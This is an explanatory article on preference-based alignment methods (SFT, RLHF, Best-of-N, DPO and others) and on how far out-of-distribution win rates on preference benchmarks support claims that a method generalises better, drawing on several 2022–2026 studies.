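# What out-of-distribution gains on preference benchmarks show about how well alignment methods generalise

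## Preference training and the claim of better generalisation

A language model that has only been pre-trained predicts how a text continues and does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers turn it into an assistant with an alignment method, a training procedure meant to make the model behave as its developers or users want. The best-known alignment methods use human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred ones.

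Researchers who compare alignment methods often test the trained models on two sets of prompts. In-distribution (ID) prompts come from the same source as the training prompts. Out-of-distribution (OOD) prompts come from a different source, such as news articles for a model that learned to summarise forum posts. When one method scores higher on the OOD prompts, researchers commonly conclude that it generalises better. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) drew this conclusion about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*.

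The conclusion matters because developers cannot collect preferences for every request users might send a deployed assistant, so they depend on behaviour learned from one set of prompts carrying over to the rest. When Kirk and colleagues wrote, assistants seemed to handle a wide range of requests well, but nobody knew whether this was due to the training method, the size of the model or the breadth of its data, so developers risked spending money on the wrong one.

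### One prompt through the training methods

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the data behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, using sample prompts such as "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career".

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a paid labeller writes a good answer, such as a list of five ideas, and the developers train the model to imitate it by raising the probability of each successive word. OpenAI did this with about 13,000 prompts. SFT needs someone who can write a good answer to every prompt, which is slow and expensive. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the main reason for going on to train on preferences is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

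So in the next step the SFT model writes several lists for the career prompt and a labeller ranks them. OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which yields between six and 36 pairs per prompt. From such pairs the developers train a reward model, a model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, connects that number to human choices:

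$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $A$ and $B$ are two answers to it, $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$ are their scores, and $P(A \succ B \mid x)$ is the probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the labeller's choice. This loss is 0.13 if the labeller's preferred answer leads by two points and 2.13 if it trails by two points.

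The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to the career prompt changes none of the predicted preferences. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state this formally in *Direct Preference Optimization*. A score of 3 for a list of career ideas and a score of 3 for a summary of a news article therefore need not mean equal quality. A win also does not show that an answer is good. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and all the answers may be wrong.

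Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train the assistant itself, which the technical literature calls the policy. The career prompt now comes without any human answer. The policy writes a list, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts the policy towards answers that scored well. The goal is

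$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

In this objective, $\pi$ is the policy being trained, $D$ is the collection of training prompts, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer that the policy writes, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average of the scores $r(x,y)$ over prompts and answers. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the SFT model, which stays fixed. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has drifted from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the average of the logarithm of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own answers. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises drift. Kirk and colleagues used 0.05 for their summarisation models, so the penalty lowers the reward by about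 0.23 points for an answer that training has made a hundred times as likely.

The penalty is there because the reward model learned from a limited range of answers. Rafailov and colleagues explain that it keeps the policy close to the answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring replies. Lambert calls it over-optimisation when a policy learns so much from a reward that its out-of-distribution performance drops. He reports in *Lecture 10* that the developers of several 2026 models built for tool use, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3, left the penalty out. Rewards from an automatic check of correctness are much less prone to over-optimisation than scores from a reward model, he notes, but no such check exists for a list of career ideas.

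In Best-of-N, the developer draws N answers from the SFT model, scores each one with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one, without any reinforcement learning. Kirk and colleagues set N to 16. Rafailov and colleagues went up to 128 in a dialogue task, where the gains levelled off. Developers seldom deploy the method because it has to generate N answers for every request, but it is useful in experiments. Best-of-N and RLHF use the same reward model in different ways, so comparing them helps separate the effect of the reward model from the effect of reinforcement learning.

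Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues began from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best policy $\pi^*$ takes the reference policy's probability for each answer, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. In general nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, since it sums over all possible answers. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that the policy can minimise directly on the labelled pairs:

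$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

with $y_w$ for the answer that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ for the one that lost. On the career prompt, DPO makes the winning list more probable relative to the losing one, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round. It learns only from prompts with labelled pairs. RLHF can also practise on prompts without labels, as OpenAI did with 31,000 of them, so two methods that start from the same preference data may still see different prompts.

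### Two kinds of preference benchmark

Some preference benchmarks test a policy and others test a reward model. A policy test collects the policy's answers to a fixed set of prompts. A judge, either a person or another language model, then compares each answer with a reference answer or a rival model's answer. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge picks the policy's answer. AlpacaEval, a common example, takes its prompts from various open-source instruction and dialogue datasets. Kirk and colleagues ran it with GPT-4 as the judge and an older OpenAI model's answers as the reference.

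A win rate is meaningful only relative to a particular opponent. In the human evaluations by Ouyang and colleagues, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time. Its win rate fell to 71% when the researchers began GPT-3's prompts with a few well-chosen examples.

Reward-model tests use pairs of answers that people have already labelled. They measure pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. Guessing yields 50%. ZeroEntropy's *Reward Modeling*, a vendor's guide, describes RewardBench as the standard suite, which reports accuracy separately for chat, safety, reasoning and code. Ouyang and colleagues used pairwise accuracy to check whether their reward models had merely learned the tastes of particular labellers. They split the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy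 was 72.4% for labellers whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% for the others. The drop is small, and both figures are close to the rate at which the training labellers agreed with one another, 72.6%. The test changed the labellers but kept the same kind of prompt.

### From a higher score to better generalisation

Claims of this sort date back to the first assistants. Ouyang and colleagues mainly evaluated InstructGPT on prompts from new customers, but these came from the same source as the training prompts, so the test was in-distribution. They then tried the model by hand on questions about code and on instructions in languages other than English, both very rare in the training data, and reported "promising generalization". By 2026 the claim had become course material, and Lambert devotes part of his lecture to why reinforcement learning generalises more than SFT. His main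 example is a navigation task in which the directions are compass points in training but left and right in the test. Accuracy under the new rule rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning but fell to 1.3% with SFT.

A preference benchmark records only a judge's choices, whereas a navigation task has right and wrong moves. Conclusions about generalisation therefore need more support when they are drawn from preference scores. The full inference is as follows.

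Method M scores higher than method M′ on test set T.

1. T is out of distribution in a way that matters.
2. M's advantage lies in generalisation and not only in its overall level.
3. The judge is as valid on T as on familiar prompts.
4. The result would recur with other prompts, other training runs and other test sets.
5. The method, not the training data, produced the result.

Therefore M generalises better than M′.

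Rafailov and colleagues, for example, trained one policy with DPO and another with PPO to summarise Reddit posts, then tested both on news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset. GPT-4 compared each summary with the one supplied in the dataset. With no randomness in the policies' output, DPO won 36% of these comparisons and PPO 26%. The researchers concluded only that DPO may generalise about as well as PPO, and they asked for a more comprehensive study, but a reader might take the ten-point lead as proof that DPO generalises better.

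Applying the news result to an assistant in use requires assuming that the step from forum posts to news resembles the change the assistant will face, which is doubtful if its users want summaries of legal contracts. DPO also led on the Reddit posts, by about 61% to 57%, so some of its lead on news may simply have carried over. The researchers checked GPT-4's choices against those of human raters on Reddit summaries. For the news articles, they kept the same instructions and replaced "forum post" with "news article". GPT-4 may judge news summaries just as well, but the Reddit check cannot establish that. The comparison also used a single news dataset, and another dataset or a fresh training run could have widened the lead or closed it.

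The experiment is stronger on training data. Both policies started from the same SFT model, and PPO also used unlabelled Reddit prompts that DPO did not. If extra prompts help at all, they should have helped PPO, so they are unlikely to explain DPO's lead. The premises can therefore fail separately, and strong support for one does not make up for weak support for another.

Even where all five hold, the conclusion covers only the kind of model that the researchers tested and the kind of quality that the judge assessed. People often extend it further without adding a premise, for example by treating evidence about the reward model as evidence about the policy. Ouyang and colleagues argued that InstructGPT had not overfitted to its training labellers, and they had direct evidence, since new labellers also preferred its answers to GPT-3's. But they also cited their reward models' accuracy on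 unfamiliar labellers as further evidence. That accuracy was measured on existing answers, and a reward model may misjudge the new answers that a policy writes during training.

The other extension is from preferred answers to aligned behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligns the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values. Even within their project, the standard changed. Labellers prioritised helpfulness when producing the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, so an answer preferred under the training instructions could lose under the evaluation instructions.

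## Three studies that compared alignment methods on unfamiliar prompts

After a small test on news articles, Rafailov and colleagues called for a more comprehensive study. Kirk and colleagues published one later in 2023, comparing SFT, best-of-16 and RLHF on two tasks. Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, changed the RLHF objective so that a policy would perform more evenly across its training data. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, used Kirk's instruction-following tests to compare more methods, and scored separate qualities of an answer instead of overall preference. All three groups worked mainly with 7-billion-parameter models from Meta's first two LLaMA generations, which are far weaker than the models behind current assistants.

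### Imitation against reinforcement learning

For summarisation, Kirk and colleagues trained an SFT model on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries from the TL;DR dataset. They trained a reward model on about 64,000 comparisons in which paid annotators had chosen the better of two summaries. The in-distribution test used other Reddit posts, and the out-of-distribution test used news articles from CNN/DailyMail. The researchers chose their training settings using only Reddit posts, as a developer would have to do before deployment.

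For instruction following, Kirk and colleagues used models that another team had released with AlpacaFarm, a research framework for learning from human feedback. The SFT model had been trained on answers from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the reward model on human comparisons of the SFT model's answers. Kirk and colleagues generated a new in-distribution test set with AlpacaFarm's method to ensure that none of its prompts had been used in training. They used AlpacaEval for the milder distribution shift. For the harder one, they used text-davinci-003 to generate a new set, Sequential Instructions, in which each prompt requires several linked steps. One example is to sort five emotions into two categories and explain why each belongs there.

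GPT-4 judged the answers, and the researchers calculated three measures from its choices. The first was the win rate against a reference answer. The second was the generalisation gap, which is the in-distribution win rate minus the out-of-distribution one, so a smaller gap means a model's win rate falls less on new prompts. The third was the change in head-to-head win rate between policies from familiar to unfamiliar prompts.

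On summaries, best-of-16 beat RLHF and RLHF beat SFT, both on Reddit posts and on news. All three did worse on news by similar amounts, and Kirk and colleagues concluded that none of them had a particular advantage in generalisation on this task. They explained why best-of-16 dropped as much as SFT by pointing to the reward model, whose accuracy barely fell on news. The whole loss therefore probably came from the SFT model that wrote the candidate summaries.

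The paper plots these win rates as bars and gives numbers only for a small check, in which GPT-4 and human raters judged the same 25 prompts from each test set.

| Win rate against the reference summary | RLHF, Reddit | SFT, Reddit | RLHF, news | SFT, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40% | 40% | 24% | 8% |
| Human raters | 48% | 40% | 30% | 30% |

With GPT-4 as the judge, RLHF lost 16 points on news and SFT lost 32. With human raters, RLHF lost 18 points and SFT lost 10. GPT-4 and the human raters therefore disagree about which method generalised better, but 25 prompts are far too few to settle it, since GPT-4's 24% and 8% correspond to six articles and two.

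The methods ranked differently on instruction following, where RLHF came first on every test set, followed by best-of-16 and then SFT. The three had about the same generalisation gap on AlpacaEval, but on Sequential Instructions the RLHF model's performance dropped much less than the others'. Kirk and colleagues suggested that RLHF's advantage over SFT may grow as prompts differ more from the training data. They thought this might explain why users find RLHF models so much better, since people send assistants many prompts unlike that data.

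The abstract turns this into a general claim that RLHF "generalises better than SFT to new inputs", particularly under larger shifts. The discussion at the end of the paper is more careful, and describes the results as "mixed" once a measure controls for in-distribution performance. By that measure, RLHF did better on the hardest instruction-following shift and "similarly or slightly worse than SFT" on less difficult ones. The abstract is easiest to defend if "generalises better" means a higher score on unfamiliar prompts. If it means a smaller drop from in-distribution performance, only one test set supports it. The researchers also considered the move from forum posts to news a difficult shift, and RLHF gained no such advantage there.

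In head-to-head comparisons, the win rates of RLHF and best-of-16 against SFT each rose by about 3.5 points from the familiar instructions to AlpacaEval. In their results section, the researchers took this as a sign that both methods generalise better than SFT even on AlpacaEval, where the gaps had shown no difference. But in the discussion, they cited head-to-head performance as part of the evidence that RLHF does no better, or slightly worse, on the easier shifts. These two readings contradict each other for AlpacaEval. The rise is also small enough that a different sample of prompts might have changed the result.

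Later papers have tended to repeat the abstract. Janiak and colleagues summarised the study as showing that RLHF improves generalisation and reduces diversity, and didn't mention the mixed results. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) also started from the positive claim in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, which offers a mathematical account of the "empirically observed generalization" of models after RLHF. They assumed a linear reward model and training data that cover the key features, and proved a generalisation bound of order $n^{-1/2}$, so four times as many training examples halve the bound. Their proof used algorithmic stability, a framework that normally compares performance on the training sample with performance on new examples from the same source. Such a bound gives no reason to expect that RLHF will lose less performance than SFT when the prompts change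 from Reddit posts to news.

Kirk and colleagues also ran a second set of summarisation experiments, using Meta's older OPT models in five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They split the Reddit data in three ways: short posts for training and long ones for testing, negative posts for training and positive ones for testing, or posts from a relationship forum for training and all others for testing. A reward model trained on the undivided data replaced GPT-4 as judge. At the largest size, best-of-N again beat RLHF and RLHF beat SFT, on both familiar and unfamiliar posts. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar posts shrank more clearly with size for RLHF than for SFT, so scale may favour RLHF. But for SFT, the splits by sentiment and forum produced almost no gap, so only the split by length tested generalisation at all severely.

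RLHF clearly reduced the diversity of summaries in these experiments. The researchers sampled 16 summaries of each post and measured how much they differed. On a measure of difference in meaning, which compares numerical representations of the texts, the largest OPT model scored 0.06 after RLHF and 0.45 after SFT. With LLaMA, too, RLHF made the summaries of a given post much more alike. A stronger KL penalty reduced diversity further and hurt performance, even though it keeps the policy closer to the more varied SFT model. The loss of diversity seems to depend on the task. Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in their first tests on instructions, and when Janiak and colleagues applied a similar measure to familiar instructions, their PPO model scored 0.264 and the SFT model 0.258.

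It remains unclear why RLHF would generalise better. Kirk and colleagues reported two possible explanations but did not test them. The first comes from older work on reinforcement learning, in which learners that practise in situations outside the demonstrations often do better than learners that only copy. RLHF similarly trains the model on its own answers rather than a demonstrator's. The second, from the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg, is that SFT trains a model to state things that nothing in its pre-training supports, whereas RLHF can reward it for answers that fit what it already represents.

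### Training for even performance across groups

Zheng and colleagues designed their method to address a weakness in standard RLHF, which maximises the average reward. A policy can raise that average quickly on easy prompts while making little progress on hard ones, and it will then do badly if new users send more hard prompts. Their method uses invariant learning, which trains a model to perform equally well on different groups of data, in the hope that patterns that hold in every training group will also hold in new groups.

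Earlier methods of this kind mostly relied on people to define the groups, for example by topic or source. This takes a lot of work, and nobody knows in advance which division matters. In reinforcement learning the data also keep changing, because the policy generates new answers throughout training. Zheng and colleagues therefore designed a method that finds the groups during training.

PPO already trains a second network next to the policy, the critic, which estimates how much reward an answer will collect. The researchers added a small classifier to the critic's last layer. For each training prompt and the policy's answer to it, together written $\tau$, the classifier outputs a probability $p_\phi(g\mid\tau)$ that the pair belongs to group $g$. The next step is to average the returns within each group, where the return is roughly the total reward an answer collects, and to compute how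 far the group averages lie apart:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{var}}(\theta,\phi) = \mathrm{Var}\big(R_{g_1}(\theta),\, R_{g_2}(\theta),\, \ldots,\, R_{g_M}(\theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the policy's parameters, $\phi$ the classifier's parameters, and $R_g$ the average return in group $g$. The experiments used two groups, so the variance of the average returns is a quarter of the squared difference between them.

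Training adjusts the classifier to make this variance as large as possible. In other words, it searches for the division of the data on which the policy's performance is most uneven. In the experiments this separated an easy group, where reward rose fast and fluctuated, from a difficult group, where it rose slowly and steadily. The policy then trains on a modified goal:

$$\max_{\theta}\; J(\theta) \;-\; \beta_{\mathrm{policy}}\,\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{var}}(\theta,\phi)$$

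$J(\theta)$ is the usual expected-return objective, and $\beta_{\mathrm{policy}}$ sets the weight of the new penalty. Training alternates between redrawing the groups to widen the difference between them and updating the policy to narrow it.

Suppose the groups are equally large and their average returns are 9 and 4. The overall average is 6.5 and the variance is 6.25, so with a weight of 1 the goal has a value of 0.25. A policy with returns of 7 and 5 has a lower average, 6, but a variance of only 1, so its value is 5 and training would push towards it. But returns of 5 and 4 also beat the original policy, with a value of 4.25, even though they are worse for the easy group and no better for the hard one. The size of this risk depends on the weight, since a small penalty cannot outweigh a large loss of reward.

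The method also varies the KL penalty, which in ordinary RLHF has the same strength for all data:

$$r_{\mathrm{total}} = r(x,y) \;-\; \eta\; p_\phi(g_{\mathrm{high}}\mid x,y)\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The coefficient $\eta$ sets the full strength of the KL penalty, and $g_{\mathrm{high}}$ is the group with the higher returns. The method scales the penalty on each answer by the probability that the classifier puts it in that group, so an answer with a probability of 20% gets 20% of the full penalty. This lets the policy move further from the SFT model on difficult data, where it can still improve most. It also raises the risk of over-optimisation on that data, because the KL penalty guards against it.

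Zheng and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B. For dialogue, they trained the model first on 52,000 conversations that users had shared online, then on Anthropic's public preference data, which has separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness. For summaries, they used the Reddit dataset. They compared the new method with the SFT model, PPO with and without a KL penalty, and DPO. They showed GPT-4 the answers in random order and told it to ignore irrelevant factors such as length. The human judges did not know which method had produced which answer. The table gives the percentages of familiar prompts on which the new method won and lost each comparison; the rest were ties.

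| Prompts and judge (won / lost) | Against SFT | Against PPO, no KL penalty | Against PPO with KL penalty | Against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, GPT-4 | 58.9 / 19.8 | 58.2 / 16.5 | 40.4 / 25.9 | 29.6 / 29.5 |
| Harmful requests, human | 57.4 / 17.3 | 65.8 / 8.4 | 38.7 / 25.8 | 30.5 / 26.5 |
| Helpfulness, GPT-4 | 39.6 / 7.7 | 40.1 / 4.8 | 29.5 / 6.7 | 33.2 / 13.9 |
| Helpfulness, human | 38.5 / 12.1 | 38.0 / 9.5 | 28.5 / 10.8 | 30.3 / 13.2 |
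| Reddit summaries, GPT-4 | 77.8 / 9.8 | 46.3 / 32.2 | 34.1 / 17.7 | 30.4 / 21.5 |
| Reddit summaries, human | 74.3 / 14.3 | 44.2 / 30.8 | 37.1 / 20.2 | 32.1 / 22.3 |

The method won more often than it lost in every comparison except one, a tie with DPO on harmful requests in the GPT-4 evaluation. It beat SFT by a much larger margin than it beat DPO or PPO with the usual penalty. DPO and PPO are fairer comparisons because they also learned from preferences and both have a term that keeps the policy near the SFT model.

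For the out-of-distribution test, Zheng and colleagues used harmful requests from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University, and news articles from CNN/DailyMail, with GPT-4 as the judge. The main text describes no such test for helpfulness and does not state how many prompts each comparison used. The researchers reported that their method still beat its opponents and that its win rates were mostly higher than on familiar prompts, though on news summaries they fell slightly against SFT and DPO. The fall against SFT fits what Kirk and colleagues found, because training with a reward model did not extend its lead over SFT in either study when the test moved from Reddit posts to news.

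Ties also became rarer on the unfamiliar prompts. When ties fall, wins and losses can both rise, so a higher win rate alone is weak evidence of a larger advantage. A drop in losses is stronger evidence, and the researchers pointed to one on summaries, where their method lost to PPO in 32.2% of comparisons on Reddit posts but only 12.8% on news.

That comparison was against PPO without a KL penalty, which the researchers found became unstable on the dialogue data and tended to produce meaningless text. If PPO without the penalty also did badly on news, the new method would lose less often without having improved. The new method's own KL penalty could prevent the same problem, but ordinary PPO with a penalty would then get much of the same benefit. The fall from 32.2% to 12.8% therefore cannot show that consistent performance across groups was the cause.

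Zheng and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately, comparing each version against PPO with the usual KL penalty. Without the group penalty, the win rate on harmful requests fell from 40.4% to 31.1%, and the loss rate rose from 25.9% to 30.1%. Without the adaptive KL penalty, the win rate fell only to 35.2%. The order was the same for helpfulness and summaries, so the group penalty seems to contribute most of the gain. But these prompts were all familiar. The researchers also attributed the out-of-distribution results to group invariance, and to support that they would have needed to run the same comparison on PKU-SafeRLHF and the news articles.

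There is also a theoretical objection to the mechanism. In *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (2022), Chen, Xiong and colleagues showed that methods which infer their own groups can leave a model dependent on a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Equalising performance across groups helps only if the pattern works better in some groups than in others. For example, a policy may learn to write long answers because the reward model favours length. If length raises the reward equally for easy and difficult prompts, it creates no difference between the two groups, so the variance penalty does not discourage long answers. The policy will then also write them for prompts where users want a short answer.

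Chen and colleagues studied classifiers, so their result does not prove that the policy of Zheng and colleagues fails in this way. It does show that a method described as "invariant" is not guaranteed to generalise. Dividing data into easy and difficult cases helps if new prompts differ from old ones mainly in the proportion of difficult cases, but it helps much less if they differ in what makes an answer good.

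### Separate scores for separate qualities

A single preference judgement mixes accuracy, length, tone and other qualities. Janiak and colleagues scored five qualities separately: factuality, conciseness, safety, diversity and proactivity. They called an answer proactive if it refuses a harmful request and offers constructive guidance. Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model than those tested, was the main judge for every quality except diversity. It compared each answer with a reference answer on one quality at a time, and the score is the share of prompts on which the answer was at least as good as the reference.

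The researchers started from LLaMA 7B fine-tuned with AlpacaFarm's SFT recipe and trained further versions with PPO, DPO and two newer methods. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) uses single answers marked as desirable or undesirable, so it needs no pairs. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss and needs no reference policy. Best-of-16 used the reward model from the PPO training. The training data for all these methods combined 9,686 AlpacaFarm examples with 10,796 safety examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, which was not used to train the SFT model. Zheng and colleagues had used PKU-SafeRLHF as an out-of-distribution test, but here it was training data. This study tested unfamiliar prompts with the Reddit posts on which the other two groups had trained.

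The next table gives percentage scores on 1,033 familiar instructions and the generalisation gaps, in percentage points, on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval and the 533 of Sequential Instructions. A negative gap means that the model scored higher on the unfamiliar prompts. All the figures come from answers sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves considerable randomness in the choice of words.

| Method | Factuality: familiar | Gap, AlpacaEval | Gap, Sequential | Conciseness: familiar | Gap, AlpacaEval | Gap, Sequential |
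|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 74.0 | 13.5 | −1.8 | 61.2 | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Best-of-16 | 75.6 | 13.0 | −7.3 | 50.6 | 17.1 | 13.3 |
| PPO | 77.6 | 18.8 | 2.2 | 62.1 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| DPO | 76.5 | 10.3 | −8.5 | 43.1 | 17.5 | 13.4 |
| KTO | 79.7 | 12.8 | −6.1 | 40.1 | 8.2 | 2.2 |
| ORPO | 77.6 | 15.5 | −3.4 | 61.9 | 17.8 | 9.0 |

In Janiak and colleagues' results, PPO had the largest drop in factuality from familiar prompts to both unfamiliar test sets, although they wrote that SFT generalised worst in factuality and that this agrees with Kirk and colleagues. PPO scored higher than SFT on familiar prompts (77.6% to 74.0%), but lower on AlpacaEval (58.9% to 60.5%) and Sequential Instructions (75.4% to 75.8%).

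This is the closest the later study comes to repeating the earlier one, with the same model size and the same two test sets. The result does not support the advantage that Kirk and colleagues found for RLHF on Sequential Instructions, but it does not refute it either, because the PPO model was also trained on safety data, a different model was the judge, and the judge assessed only factuality. RLHF may have won in the earlier study through qualities such as style or completeness. Janiak and colleagues warned that the win rates in earlier work may reflect more than accuracy. Five of the six methods also scored higher for factuality on Sequential Instructions than on familiar prompts, which makes it doubtful that this set is the harder test for every quality.

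Much of the order is reversed for conciseness. DPO had the smallest factuality gaps but some of the largest conciseness gaps. Conciseness fell least for PPO on AlpacaEval and for KTO on Sequential Instructions, though KTO started from the lowest score in the table. The AlpacaFarm preferences generally favour longer answers, and the DPO and KTO models became wordier than the SFT model. The PPO model did not, and the researchers suggested that the added safety examples may have reduced its tendency to write long answers.

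The conciseness gaps on the Reddit posts can be misleading. SFT, PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO all scored between 52.9% and 53.7% on these posts, yet the gap was 8.3 points for SFT, −10.3 for DPO and −12.8 for KTO. The gaps differ almost entirely because DPO and KTO had been so wordy on familiar instructions. Janiak and colleagues nonetheless concluded that DPO and KTO "performed exceptionally well" at summarising. Only best-of-16 scored very differently on the posts, at 12.0%, probably because its reward model kept picking the longer summaries.

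The factuality gaps for the same posts are even harder to interpret. On instructions, the score is the judge's comparison with a reference answer. On Reddit summaries, the researchers used a separate classifier to detect claims the post does not support. The difference between the two scores therefore reflects both the change in prompts and the change in how factuality was measured.

Janiak and colleagues found no method that was best on everything. DPO and KTO led on factuality, DPO and PPO led on safety, and PPO best balanced brief answers with helpful refusals. The researchers also paired each set of unfamiliar instructions with a set of harmful requests and averaged the gaps over all five qualities. PPO had the smallest average gap with AlpacaEval and the first safety set, at 10.0 points against 12.1 for DPO. DPO had the smallest with Sequential Instructions and the second safety set,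 at 4.7 points against 7.9 for PPO. The method that generalised best on average therefore depended on the pair of test sets.

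## What makes a test prompt out of distribution

Test sets can rank methods differently because they differ from the training data in different ways. Scores on a test set are evidence of generalisation only if it differs from the training data in a way that matters, and calling it out of distribution doesn't guarantee that. According to Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, researchers for decades usually required only that test data differ from training data, which they achieved by splitting one dataset at random. Requiring test data from a different source is stricter but still vague, because preference data have several parts that can each change separately.

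A preference record consists of a prompt $x$, two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a label $s$ that marks the preferred one. Its probability is a product of three factors:

$$p(x,y_1,y_2,s) \;=\; p(x)\;\, p(y_1,y_2\mid x)\;\, p(s\mid x,y_1,y_2)$$

A distribution shift is a change in at least one of them.

### Prompts, answers and standards

In a prompt shift, $p_{\text{test}}(x) \neq p_{\text{train}}(x)$. For example, a policy that learned to summarise forum posts receives news articles. Statisticians call this a covariate shift if the other two factors stay the same.

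In an answer shift, $p_{\text{test}}(y\mid x) \neq p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)$. RLHF causes such a shift by itself. AlpacaFarm's reward model, for example, learned from the SFT model's answers. Reinforcement learning then changes what the policy writes, so the reward model has to score unfamiliar answers even when every prompt is familiar. The exact solution of the RLHF objective shows how strong this effect can be. For two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt,

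$$\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)} \;=\; \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b\mid x)}\; \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,a)-r(x,b)}{\beta}\Big)$$

With $\beta = 0.05$, the value in the summarisation experiments of Kirk and colleagues, the exact solution multiplies the odds of $a$ over $b$ by 7.4 if $a$ scores 0.1 reward points higher, and by about 22,000 if it scores 0.5 points higher. Actual training stops short of the exact solution but moves in the same direction. Best-of-16 can make an answer at most 16 times as likely, because it only chooses among 16 answers from the SFT model. The answers scored by the same reward model may therefore shift much more under RLHF than under best-of-16.

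The preference standard shifts when the same prompt and answers are judged differently at test time, so that $p_{\text{test}}(s\mid x,y_1,y_2) \neq p_{\text{train}}(s\mid x,y_1,y_2)$. Suppose the training raters prefer the longer of two lists of career ideas 73% of the time, and new users prefer it only 27% of the time. A policy that learned the old standard well will now do worse than one that learned it badly. OpenAI's labellers changed the standard in this way when they prioritised helpfulness in training but truthfulness and harmlessness in evaluation.

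Natural test sets seldom change just one factor. Moving from Reddit posts to news changes the prompts and therefore the summaries, and it may also change the standard by which people judge them. Kirk and colleagues cite earlier work in which human annotators agreed with one another on about 70% of Reddit comparisons and 66% of news comparisons. People may want different things from a news summary, or the news summaries may have been harder to tell apart. A lower win rate on news could come from any of these changes.

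### New to which stage of training

An assistant learns from different data in pre-training, SFT, reward modelling and policy training, so a prompt can be new to one stage and familiar from another. Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on Reddit posts, but the model had already been pre-trained on a large collection of web text that almost certainly included news. Their news test was therefore out of distribution for fine-tuning but probably not for pre-training. It measured whether a skill learned on forum posts carries over to a kind of text already familiar from pre-training. Specialised documents that are rare on the web would be a stricter test.

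Whether a prompt is out-of-distribution also depends on the training set, so the label can change from study to study. Reddit posts were in-distribution for Kirk's summarisation models but out-of-distribution for Janiak and colleagues' models, which were trained on different data.

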